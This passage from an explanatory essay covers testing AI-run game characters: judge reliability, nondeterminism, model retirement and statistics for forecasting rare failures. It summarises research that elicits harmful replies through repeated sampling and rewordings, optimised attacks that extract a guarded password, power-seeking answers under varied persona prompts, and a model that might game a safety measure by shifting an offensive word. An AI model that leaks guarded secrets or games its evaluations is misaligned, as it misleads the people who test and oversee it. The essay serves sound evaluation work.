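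The two headline figures come from different sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues started with more than 110,000 exchanges and kept only those on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right speaker no more than 50% confidence. The 20 human volunteers then saw only cases that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. So neither figure describes ordinary performance, but the comparison shows that people can easily solve many cases on which a strong model of early 2025 was confidently wrong.

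Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge who can't identify the speaker can't assess the performance. That goes a little too far for games, where judges can already see the speaker's name in the transcript. But a judge of voice has to recognise when a line would suit a different character better, and this test measures something close to that. Taking a majority vote over several answers from the same judge made almost no difference. Two models that their developer had trained for role-play did worse than the originals, while models trained to reason at length did better.

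### Why a jagged judge may miss a jagged character's faults

An LLM judge has uneven abilities too, and there is reason to think its mistakes often coincide with the character's. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail the same easy questions, and three of Golsefid's four models nearly always accepted an impossible premise. If a merchant agrees that the player killed him last night and now owns the shop, a judge built on a similar model may not flag the error.

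Suppose 5% of a character's replies contain a fault and the judge misses 10% of faults in general. If the character's faults are typical, the judge will find 4.5 faulty replies in every 100, which is close to the true rate. But if the character tends to fail where the judge is also weak, and the judge misses 60% of those faults, the studio will measure a failure rate of 2% even though 5% of replies are still faulty.

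An automated judge can agree with people on nearly all replies and still miss many of the faulty ones. If 20 of 1,000 replies are faulty, a judge that catches 12 of them and wrongly flags 8 good replies agrees with people on 98.4% of the replies but misses 40% of the faulty ones. A studio needs to know this miss rate, which requires people to read a sample of the replies the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

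Giving the judge the game's records helps, because it no longer has to decide from the conversation alone whether the player delivered a moonstone. But in the film stories, one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeps the records by extracting new facts from each reply, and it also plays the difficult player and looks for contradictions. If it fails to record where someone is standing, it will have nothing to compare with a later reply that puts them somewhere else. As the player, it may also be less likely to try tricks that it would overlook as the auditor. In a real game, ordinary code can keep at least the inventory and quest records, which removes one of these sources of error.

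### What player studies can settle

The other possible oracle is the player. Players decide whether a character was enjoyable, and no judge can overrule them on that, but researchers have not agreed on how to ask them. Mian and colleagues found that 33 of the 42 papers they reviewed named the validity of evaluation as an open problem. It was the most frequently named problem, ahead of others such as invented facts and slow responses.

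Judging how well a model plays a character is hard partly because studies use incompatible scales. Some give players a questionnaire about their experience, such as the GEQ, GUESS-18 or a short form of the PXI. Others use the SUS, which measures how usable a system is, or report how often an agent completed its task. Still others use BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, so a good line that nobody had thought of would score poorly. As Mian and colleagues point out, a system with 85% task success can't be ranked against one with an average GEQ score of 3.8.

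Typical studies have only 25 to 30 participants, which makes comparison even harder. If 18 out of 30 players prefer an AI character to a scripted one, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 42% to 75%, so most players could still prefer the scripted one. Participants are also often students, who may not play like the children in a Fortnite squad.

A high rating also doesn't show that the merchant made no mistakes, since a player who talked him into giving away a sword may rate him highly for it. Mian and colleagues propose a shared benchmark with a public game, a fixed set of scenarios, correct facts and dialogue written in advance, and a standard procedure for player studies. This would let researchers compare systems on equal terms, but a studio would still have to write the correct facts for its own merchant and decide how much he can improvise.

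## Why do the usual game-testing methods not carry over?

Even after a studio has settled what its merchant must get right, it may have trouble testing him. Ordinary QA depends on being able to list what players might do, look up what should happen, repeat a failure until somebody understands it, and fix one thing without disturbing the rest. It also depends on the game staying the same between the last test and the release. None of these conditions holds reliably for an AI character, though some never fully held for ordinary games either.

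### Counting the conversations

In a small dialogue tree, a scripted guard might speak five times, with the player picking one of three replies each time. That gives 3⁵, or 243, paths through the conversation. At two minutes each, one tester could play them all in about eight hours. In practice it takes less time, because branches usually rejoin and an editor only has to read each line once.

If the player types a ten-word message to the guard, and each word has only ten plausible choices, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible opening messages. A program that tried one every second would need about 317 years to try every opening message. A conversation with five such messages from the player has 10⁵⁰ possibilities.

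Those numbers make the problem look worse than it is, since nobody tests every input to an ordinary program either. Testers divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then try a few from each. If a shop refuses to sell a sword to anyone with fewer than 20 coins, testing 19 and 20 coins is useful, but also testing 7 adds little. Testers can find the boundary by reading the code.

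A language model has no such boundary written in its code. "What does the sword cost?" and "How much for the sword?" probably belong in the same group, since paraphrasing did little harm in Golsefid's tests. But in the same tests, just a hint at the wrong method made one model fail, and a tester could not have found that boundary by reading anything. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, doesn't help either, because practically the same code runs for every message and typing "hello" covers nearly all of it.

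### Comparing a reply with a stored answer

Testers also can't rely on a single expected line. A program can check that a scripted guard speaks line 14, but a merchant run by a language model can word a correct answer in many ways. If the stored answer is "It costs 20 coins", a program that compares text will reject "Twenty, and not a coin less", which is just as correct and a better line.

*Self-Regression-Test* (2026) studied software agents that rewrite their own stored procedures, and compared ways of testing whether each rewrite has broken anything. Tests that required the exact stored output worked well on the inputs they had recorded, but their pass rate fell by 26.2 percentage points, to 71.0%, on hidden tests that included reworded requests. For tests that checked how the procedure behaved, the pass rate fell by 5.8 points, to 90.3%.

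For the merchant, a behavioural test might check that he asks for 20 coins and doesn't mention his brother. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends the same approach, checking for new factual errors or weakened refusals and ignoring changes of wording. This is better than comparing text, but somebody has to think of each property in advance. A merchant who asks for 20 coins and offers a free shield as well passes both checks.

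The recorded behaviour may also be wrong. *Self-Regression-Test* deliberately stored faulty outputs as correct ones, and the resulting tests blocked 31% of the changes that would have fixed the faults. Letting the system discard outdated checks reduced this to 8%.

### Why the same input gives different replies

Even at a temperature of zero, when the program always picks the most likely token, the same input can produce different replies because of how computers add numbers.

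A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of addition can slightly change the result because a computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

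Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions changes between identical requests. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the rounding in one player's reply. Many engineers had blamed the processor's parallel cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order, but the usual programs for generating text avoid that problem and give the same result every time for the same batch.

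This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text then builds on a different token. Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

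When the engineers forced the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, although the new code was not fully optimised. That delay might be unacceptable in a game where replies are already slow, and a studio that rents its model can't make the change itself.

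A model running on the player's own machine doesn't batch the player's requests with other people's, but the hardware varies from player to player. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses at temperature zero. The effect is worst in models that reason at length, because a rounding difference near the start can change all the reasoning that follows. A studio's test machine may therefore not reproduce what a player saw on a different graphics card.

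Developers are also losing the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as removed from the 21 October 2026 version of the company's interface. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore it, and Google says future models will return an error if developers set it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave it out whenever a model is set to reason, which GPT-6 Astra always is. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna can also run without reasoning. Google advises developers to write explicit rules into the prompt instead, which may narrow the range of replies but can't make any particular reply repeatable.

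### Bug reports and saved games

A developer normally reproduces a bug by following the steps in the bug report. Suppose the merchant gives away the sword in one reply out of 20 to the same input. A developer who replays the conversation five times has a 77% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After an attempted repair, ten clean replays would be weak evidence that it worked, because there was a 60% chance of getting them even if the repair did nothing. The report needs to include the model's whole input, the reply and the model version, and even then the developer may have to run the input many times to see the fault.

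Variation can also hide ordinary programming errors. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep clearing it at every turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), staff at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither their own use nor their evaluations reproduced the problem, and they needed more than a week to confirm the cause. A merchant character who forgets a discount may have the same kind of bug, but testers who expect the model to forget things may never look for it.

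AI characters are also hard to restore from a saved game. Mian and colleagues note that the game would have to save the character's memory, the conversation so far and the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. The first two are just text, but restoring the seed may not reproduce the character's responses. In documentation from 2025, Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the seed is fixed.

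Testers often start from a game saved just before the moment they want to check. Loading it restores the player's coins, but the merchant may not say the same thing next. This is a nuisance for testers, and players could exploit it by reloading until a gatekeeper lets them in, a trick they already use in games with random fights. Old saves also cause trouble after an update, because the new model has to continue a conversation that the old one partly wrote, including any promises the character made.

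### When a fix breaks something else

Blocking a word can spoil harmless sentences, as Epic's trouble with Vader and cigarettes suggested. The effects of changing the prompt are harder to limit, because the model processes the whole prompt before every reply.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested this on two small models with 30 cases for each of three tasks. The models had to extract facts into a strict format that a program could read, answer questions from supplied documents with citations, and follow instructions about things like length and layout. The table shows how many cases passed every check under four of the five prompts.

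| Model and task | Basic prompt | General rules added to the request | Longer system prompt | Guidance worded to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, strict format | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, answers from documents | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B, strict format | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B, answers from documents | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
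| Llama 3 8B, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

The rules that raised Qwen's score for strict format from 4 to 22 also cut its score for answering from documents from 26 to 9. A game character may need both skills in one reply, such as when it must answer from the lore it has been given and return a correctly formatted value to open a gate. A studio that added such rules to fix the gate, and then retested only the gate, would miss any loss in the character's ability to answer from the lore.

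With 30 cases per score, many of the smaller differences could be chance, but the fall from 26 to 9 is too large for that. The checks were crude and looked for a citation mark and certain expected words, so some failed answers may have been right but badly cited. Commey wrote both the prompts and the tests, and ran each case once. Both models are old, though small enough to run on a player's machine.

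Stronger models have the problem too. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make Claude Code less wordy by adding a line to its system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing found no regression. After complaints about quality, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop on two models. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it. A game studio might well want a similar limit, because spoken lines have to be short, and it would probably have fewer evaluations for detecting the damage.

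It can be hard to tell whether an edit has made a character worse. Suppose five tests that used to pass now fail, and six that used to fail now pass. In a scripted game, each of the five new failures would point to something broken. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to track groups of related cases, called slices, because single cases are too erratic and an overall score can hide a decline in one area. The model should do uniformly well or uniformly badly within a slice, which may be difficult to arrange for a model with uneven abilities. In the exam of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, the best models usually failed just one question in a family of four, so a slice called "haggling" could score well even if the character always failed at one kind of haggling.

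### Models that change or disappear

A studio that never changes its prompt may still have to repeat its tests because the model it uses is retired. Every Claude model available when *Where Winds Meet* came out in China, in December 2024, has since been retired, according to the dates in Anthropic's list. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stopped working on 30 November 2026, after about 14 months, and many online games run for much longer than that.

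OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview. GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, six months after the announcement. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, with only three months' notice according to the published schedule. A studio that trains a custom version of a model loses it when OpenAI shuts down the model it was built on.

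A retired model fails visibly because requests to it return an error, but an automatic replacement is easier to miss. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that on 1 December 2026 Google announced automatic routing for some older Gemini models, so that existing software may continue to work. If a newer model answers the requests, the character will keep talking, but the studio's tests will have been run on the older model.

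Model suppliers report that behaviour changes between versions. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption, and that it may repeat favourite phrases across sessions. Neither is a fault in an office assistant, but players would soon notice if a guard kept repeating a phrase that no writer had given him. Google says that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite keeps to a persona better than version 3.1 did. An update can therefore make a character better or worse, and the studio has to retest to find out which.

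A generally stronger model can be worse than an older one at a narrow job. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared models at writing Python programs and found that GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing imports (imports are the lines that load outside code). Both models are now out of date, and neither was playing a character.

A studio that ships the model with its game, as KRAFTON does with PUBG Ally, can keep the same model for as long as it likes, because no outside provider can retire it. But the studio has to use a small model and test it on many kinds of hardware.

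### Several players, several languages

All the systems that Mian and colleagues reviewed assume one player talking to one character. In a shared game, what one player says can change the character for everyone who speaks to it later in the session. If a player persuades the merchant that all archers are thieves, the merchant may refuse to serve the next archer, who won't know why. That archer's bug report would leave out the message that caused the refusal.

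The order in which players' messages arrive also matters. If four players each send three messages, and each player's own messages stay in sequence, there are 369,600 possible orders. Giving every player a separate conversation would remove most of this variation, but then the merchant could promise his last sword to one player and have no record of it when talking to another in the same squad.

Translation adds more testing for an AI character than for a scripted one. In a scripted game, translators work from finished lines, and translating a line doesn't change its effect on the quest. Testers have to check the wording and whether it fits on the screen, but most quest tests carry over. With an AI character, the language is part of the model's input, so it can change what the character knows, refuses or gives away. Mian and colleagues report that leading models work noticeably worse outside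 English, especially in languages with little training text. The gap may be narrower in the newest models, but a studio can't assume it has closed in the small model it uses. Running 500 test conversations in each of 12 languages produces 6,000 conversations, and people who know each language have to judge many of them. The studio has to repeat this work when the model changes.

### Games already test random systems

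An experienced game tester might object that much of this is familiar. Games have long used dice, shuffled cards and treasure chests with random contents, and some generate whole levels at random. Testers check a large sample of outcomes rather than every one. If a chest should contain a rare sword 1% of the time, a program can open it 100,000 times and check that it produces about 1,000 swords, give or take about 60. A program can also generate 10,000 levels and check that each has a reachable exit. Players of complicated games also combine the rules in ways the designers never imagined, and studios release those games anyway and fix the problems later.

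Much of the objection is correct. Studios have long dealt with random output, too many cases to try, and players who hunt for exploits, and testing AI characters requires the statistical thinking they developed for those problems. Regressions are also an old problem, and online games have long depended on other companies' services.

But the chest follows a rule that somebody at the studio wrote. If too many swords come out, a programmer can reproduce the faulty chest exactly from a saved seed and find the line responsible. A few lines of code can check whether a level has an exit, but a person or another language model has to judge whether the merchant gave too much away. The biggest difference is how well tests predict the next case. Testing 100,000 chests gives excellent evidence about the next one because every chest follows the same rule. The merchant's abilities are uneven, so even 100,000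 good conversations with him are much weaker evidence about the next.

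## How many test conversations would reveal a rare failure?

If every exchange with the merchant had the same small chance of a fault, just as every chest has the same chance of holding a rare sword, a studio could calculate exactly what to conclude from a round of testing that found no faults. Even in this best case, the result is discouraging for a popular game.

### The arithmetic of a popular game

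Take the 50 million exchanges a day that Mian and colleagues calculate for a million players. Suppose the merchant wrongly gives away a sword in one exchange out of 100,000. Players will then receive about 500 free swords a day. A studio that tries 10,000 exchanges before release will see nothing wrong with a probability of

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

If a fault occurs once in 100,000 exchanges, a studio would need about 300,000 test exchanges for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A player who has 50 exchanges a day has a 1 in 2,000 chance of meeting it on a given day and about a one in six chance over a year. Across a million such players, it would occur about 500 times a day. A studio might accept that many failures if characters were giving away free swords, but not if they were using slurs.

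Usually the studio doesn't know the rate and has only a clean test run. Suppose it tries n exchanges and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because log(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n test conversations produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

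| Clean test exchanges | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 150,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 150 |
| 150 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, so a character with 10,000 clean exchanges may fail far less often than its limit in the table. But to show that it fails no more than once a day across all players, the studio would have to run 150 million exchanges without a failure, as many as those players would have in three days. A single failure in n test exchanges raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Strictly speaking, the studio would also have to restart the count whenever it edits the prompt or changes the model.

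### Why jagged abilities make the limit too optimistic

The rule of three assumes that the studio draws its test messages independently and at random from the messages players will send. If it could do that, the limit would hold for the average failure rate, however uneven the character's abilities were. But testers tend to write many versions of messages they have already thought of.

Suppose a studio sends 100 different messages 100 times each and gets 10,000 good replies. If the merchant handles each message either always well or always badly, the repeats add no information, and the studio has effectively run only 100 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3%, which allows 1.5 million failures a day instead of 15,000. A real character would fall between this case and one where every reply is independent, as the models did in Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions. Exchanges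 within one conversation aren't independent either, because they share a history.

Rewording the messages helps less than it might seem. Paraphrasing did little harm to accuracy in Golsefid's mathematics tests, but rare failures may be more sensitive to wording, because a paraphrase can make a very unlikely answer common without changing the usual one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request, about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the small model Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply about once in eight million tries, but 28% of the time for the worst of the 25 rewordings. That case is extreme, but changes of several orders of magnitude also appeared elsewhere.

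Players also change the failure rate after release by copying one another. If 1% of the million players try a shared exploit once a day and it works one time in 20, it adds 500 failures a day, even if testers rarely or never tried it.

### Sending the same message many times

Sending the same message repeatedly measures how often it produces a given unwanted behaviour. Its elicitation probability is the chance that it does so in one sampled reply. A message with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually pass a single test, but a player who can clear the conversation and resend it, as in Where Winds Meet, has a 63% chance of triggering the behaviour at least once in 100 attempts.

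Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

A language model graded these replies, and even a tiny error rate matters over 10,000 attempts at each request. If the grader wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests that a model had always refused. Its error rate was evidently lower for the model Olmo-3-7B, since only 17.9% of requests ever produced a flagged reply, but some of the flags for Llama may still be mistakes.

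In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrows a method from engineers, who heat and shake electronic parts to expose faults quickly. Broadwater sent four models 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk, first three times each and then 100 times each, at a sampling temperature of zero. With three tries per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly equal safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 tries, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

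Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides such differences. Shallow testing certainly hides which prompts fail occasionally, but it can't explain the whole gap, because taking more samples makes an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Under Broadwater's scoring scheme, Gemma's replies in the longer test would have earned about 0.88, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The two tests probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how they were graded.

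The failure rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If only harmful replies count, Gemma had about 5,400 failures per 100,000 and GPT-OSS about 1,300. Counting replies that stop short of a clear refusal raises Gemma's figure to 19,500 and GPT-OSS's to 1,700. Counting gibberish as well raises GPT-OSS's to 7,800 and doesn't change Gemma's. Gemma therefore failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition. A studio would likewise have to decide whether it is a failure when a merchant dodges a question about his brother without refusing to answer it.

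Broadwater found that the estimates settled after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That is enough for failures as common as these, but 50 replies without a failure show only that a message causes one less than 6% of the time. With a fixed number of exchanges, a studio can best estimate the average failure rate by sending a new message each time. Repeating messages is better for finding dangerous ones and for forecasting how bad untried ones might be.

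### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how a model will handle many more messages than anyone has tested. An ordinary test records only whether a reply was good or bad. An elicitation probability measures how likely a message is to cause a failure, so a studio can learn from it even when every reply it has seen was good.

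Suppose players send n messages with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the character replies once to each message:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 messages each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast behaviour frequency, the share of messages whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.

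The forecast starts by turning each test message's probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% become scores of −1.93, −1.53, −0.83 and 0.37. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test set. For each one, they estimate S, the share of all messages that would score higher, and then fit a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer messages reach the higher scores. Let Q be the score that one message in n exceeds. The share above Q is 1/n, so

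log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed. Converting Q back into a probability gives the forecast of the worst-query risk, exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose a studio tests 1,000 messages to the merchant. On the fitted line, one message in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. These two points give a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. For 100,000 messages, log n is 11.51, so Q = −(11.51 − 15.58)/(−5.68) = −0.72, or a probability of 13%.

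| Messages sent | Score Q | Forecast for the worst message |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 5% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1 million | −0.31 | 26% |
| 50 million | 0.38 | 50% |

The worst message in the test set almost always gets a good reply, but the forecast for a full day of play includes a message that gets a bad reply half the time. The last row extends the line much further than Jones and colleagues tested it, since their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their test sets.

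The expected straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a big sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. The method assumes that this is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail becomes a straight line on this kind of plot.

### How accurate the forecasts were

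In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 questions about chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured how likely four versions of Claude from 2024 were to answer each request with a particular sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk (the highest of these probabilities) among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

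The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed were often far off. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are usually more dangerous for a studio than overestimates, because they make the character look safer than it is.

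The choice of test messages made a large difference, because the line depends on only ten of them and a few unusual ones can tilt it. The average error was a factor of about 100 with 100 test messages and about 20 with 1,000.

Two smaller experiments are closer to what a game developer would need. In one, the researchers sampled at least 100 complete replies to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 requests were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Forecasts that assumed players would send nothing worse than the worst test message were off by a factor of about 3.

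In the other, they varied the system prompt, generating about 100,000 prompts for assistants with different jobs and tones. With each prompt, they measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise unwanted answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average. A company like Epic, which hosts characters that other people write, might use this approach to forecast how badly a character would behave under the worst persona prompt, although choosing between two answers is much simpler than holding a conversation.

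### When the test set lacks a kind of message

Jones and colleagues always drew the test messages and the later ones from the same source. They did not study players who adapt to what the model does. Even with a shared source, a small test set can leave out a rare kind of message.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' prompts that were marked as toxic in a collection of chatbot conversations. The unwanted behaviour was a reply that began with an offensive word, which is close to Epic's problem with Darth Vader. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. It was too low by a factor of about 60 for one set of prompts, which Schwarzer and Niekum picked to illustrate a large error.

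In another experiment, the system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it, much like a persona prompt that forbids the merchant to mention his brother's theft. About 0.3% of the user prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Without any attacks in the test set, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. The tester would need about 940 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one attack, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

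Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. This training reduced the average squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and made leaks much less likely. A version that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the method might suit the small models that games use. But a studio would need to train on a large, realistic set of messages. The model might also learn to do well on the measure without behaving better, for example by swearing in the second word instead of the first.

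### Estimating rates too small to count

Some methods estimate the probability of a rare reply without waiting for it to appear by chance. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal calculations to make bad replies more common, then correct the estimate for that change. Suppose an altered merchant gives away the sword in 100 of 1,000 replies, and each of those replies is 10,000 times less likely to come from the unaltered merchant. The estimate for the unaltered merchant is 100/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

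This method requires a copy of the model's parameters. KRAFTON has these for PUBG Ally, but a studio that rents a model through an online service normally doesn't. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't alter the model. A program generates many replies in parallel and spends more computation on those that seem likely to end in a failure. It still has to read the model's internal signals to identify those replies.

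Methods for estimating the probability of rare events are hard to test because someone has to know the true probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used very small models, with one to four layers, and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its reference values came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs. The rarest events would still have occurred only about four times, so the reference values for those events are uncertain too.

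Several methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. An older method that uses the models' internal signals tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks an unlikely event into likelier steps (six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance, give a one in a million chance). Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more.

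To compare the methods, they score an estimate p of a true probability q with

∫ from q to p of (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The setting α determines whether underestimates or overestimates receive the larger penalty. When α is 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one that is ten times too high. When α is 2 and ε is close to zero, the penalty for the low estimate is almost five times as large as for the high one.

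When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the new method was the best or tied with the older one. When underestimates were penalized heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A studio might therefore prefer the older method for slurs in a children's game, and the more balanced new method for a merchant who occasionally forgets a price. Nobody has shown that the ranking holds for models large enough to play either character.

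### What a studio would need

Computing power may be the easiest part of testing to obtain. Broadwater estimates that generating and grading 50 replies to each of 225 prompts cost about 95 cents per model. At that price, the 150 million exchanges needed for a limit of one failure a day would cost about $13,000. A long persona prompt and a conversation history could multiply the bill several times, but a large publisher could still afford it. Forecasting also requires many replies to each message, since 100 replies can't reliably distinguish an elicitation probability of 0.1% from zero. To reduce this work, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on messages unlikely to be among the ten worst.

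A reliable grader is harder to find. If the grader wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, 150 million exchanges will produce about 150,000 false alarms, which would take 1,250 hours to read at 30 seconds each. Missed failures also weaken the rule of three. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n exchanges without a flag rises from 3/n to 5/n, so 10,000 such exchanges would still allow up to 25,000 failures a day. These methods are therefore much more practical for faults that ordinary code can detect, such as a sword leaving the shop without payment, than for a reply that spoils the plot.

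The studio also needs test messages that resemble what players will write, in roughly the same proportions and after the same kinds of conversation. None of these experiments measured failures over a long conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting real player messages in a small beta test. But these would come only from the people who joined, before players had much time to discover exploits and share them.

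## Can simulated players find the failures before real ones do?

A studio that has no players yet can try testing its game with simulated ones. A simulated player is a program, usually another language model, that plays the game or talks to its characters. The studio Weekend built two kinds for Wit's End, a fantasy game in which a language model serves as game master, narrating the scenes, speaking for the characters and deciding whether the player's actions succeed. *AI-powered testing for Wit’s end* (Shen and Tang, 2026) explains that ordinary testing was too slow because a fault might appear once in ten or twenty playthroughs and take days or weeks to reproduce by hand, while the developers were changing prompts every day.

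Weekend's gameplay agent exchanges text with the game master and is prompted to play in a particular style, such as passive, hurried or trolling. When trolling, it is supposed to misread instructions, refuse to follow the plot, suggest new places and attempt things beyond its powers, like setting fire to the town, while writing only one short sentence at a time. The browser agent opens the game's web page, reads the screen, types and clicks, so it also tests the buttons.

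In version 0.1, about 60% of the agents could not finish the first quest, mostly because of a problem with one tool call (a structured request that the game's code carries out). The game master has to call terminate_quest to end a quest, and the call often failed even when the player had met every condition. The developers rewrote the prompt for the last scene to spell out when and how to make the call. About 10% of the agents had also died before the final stage, so the developers made some early scenes easier. By version 0.3, 93.3% of the agents finished the quest.

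Shen and Tang don't say how many runs the 93.3% is based on. It could be 14 out of 15 or 28 out of 30, and with 30 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 98%. Still, a fall in the failure rate from 60% to under 7% is hard to explain by luck, and the cause was specific enough to fix.

The browser agent found quests where the game master told the player to click "Continue" but no such button appeared. A tester reading only the dialogue would have missed this.

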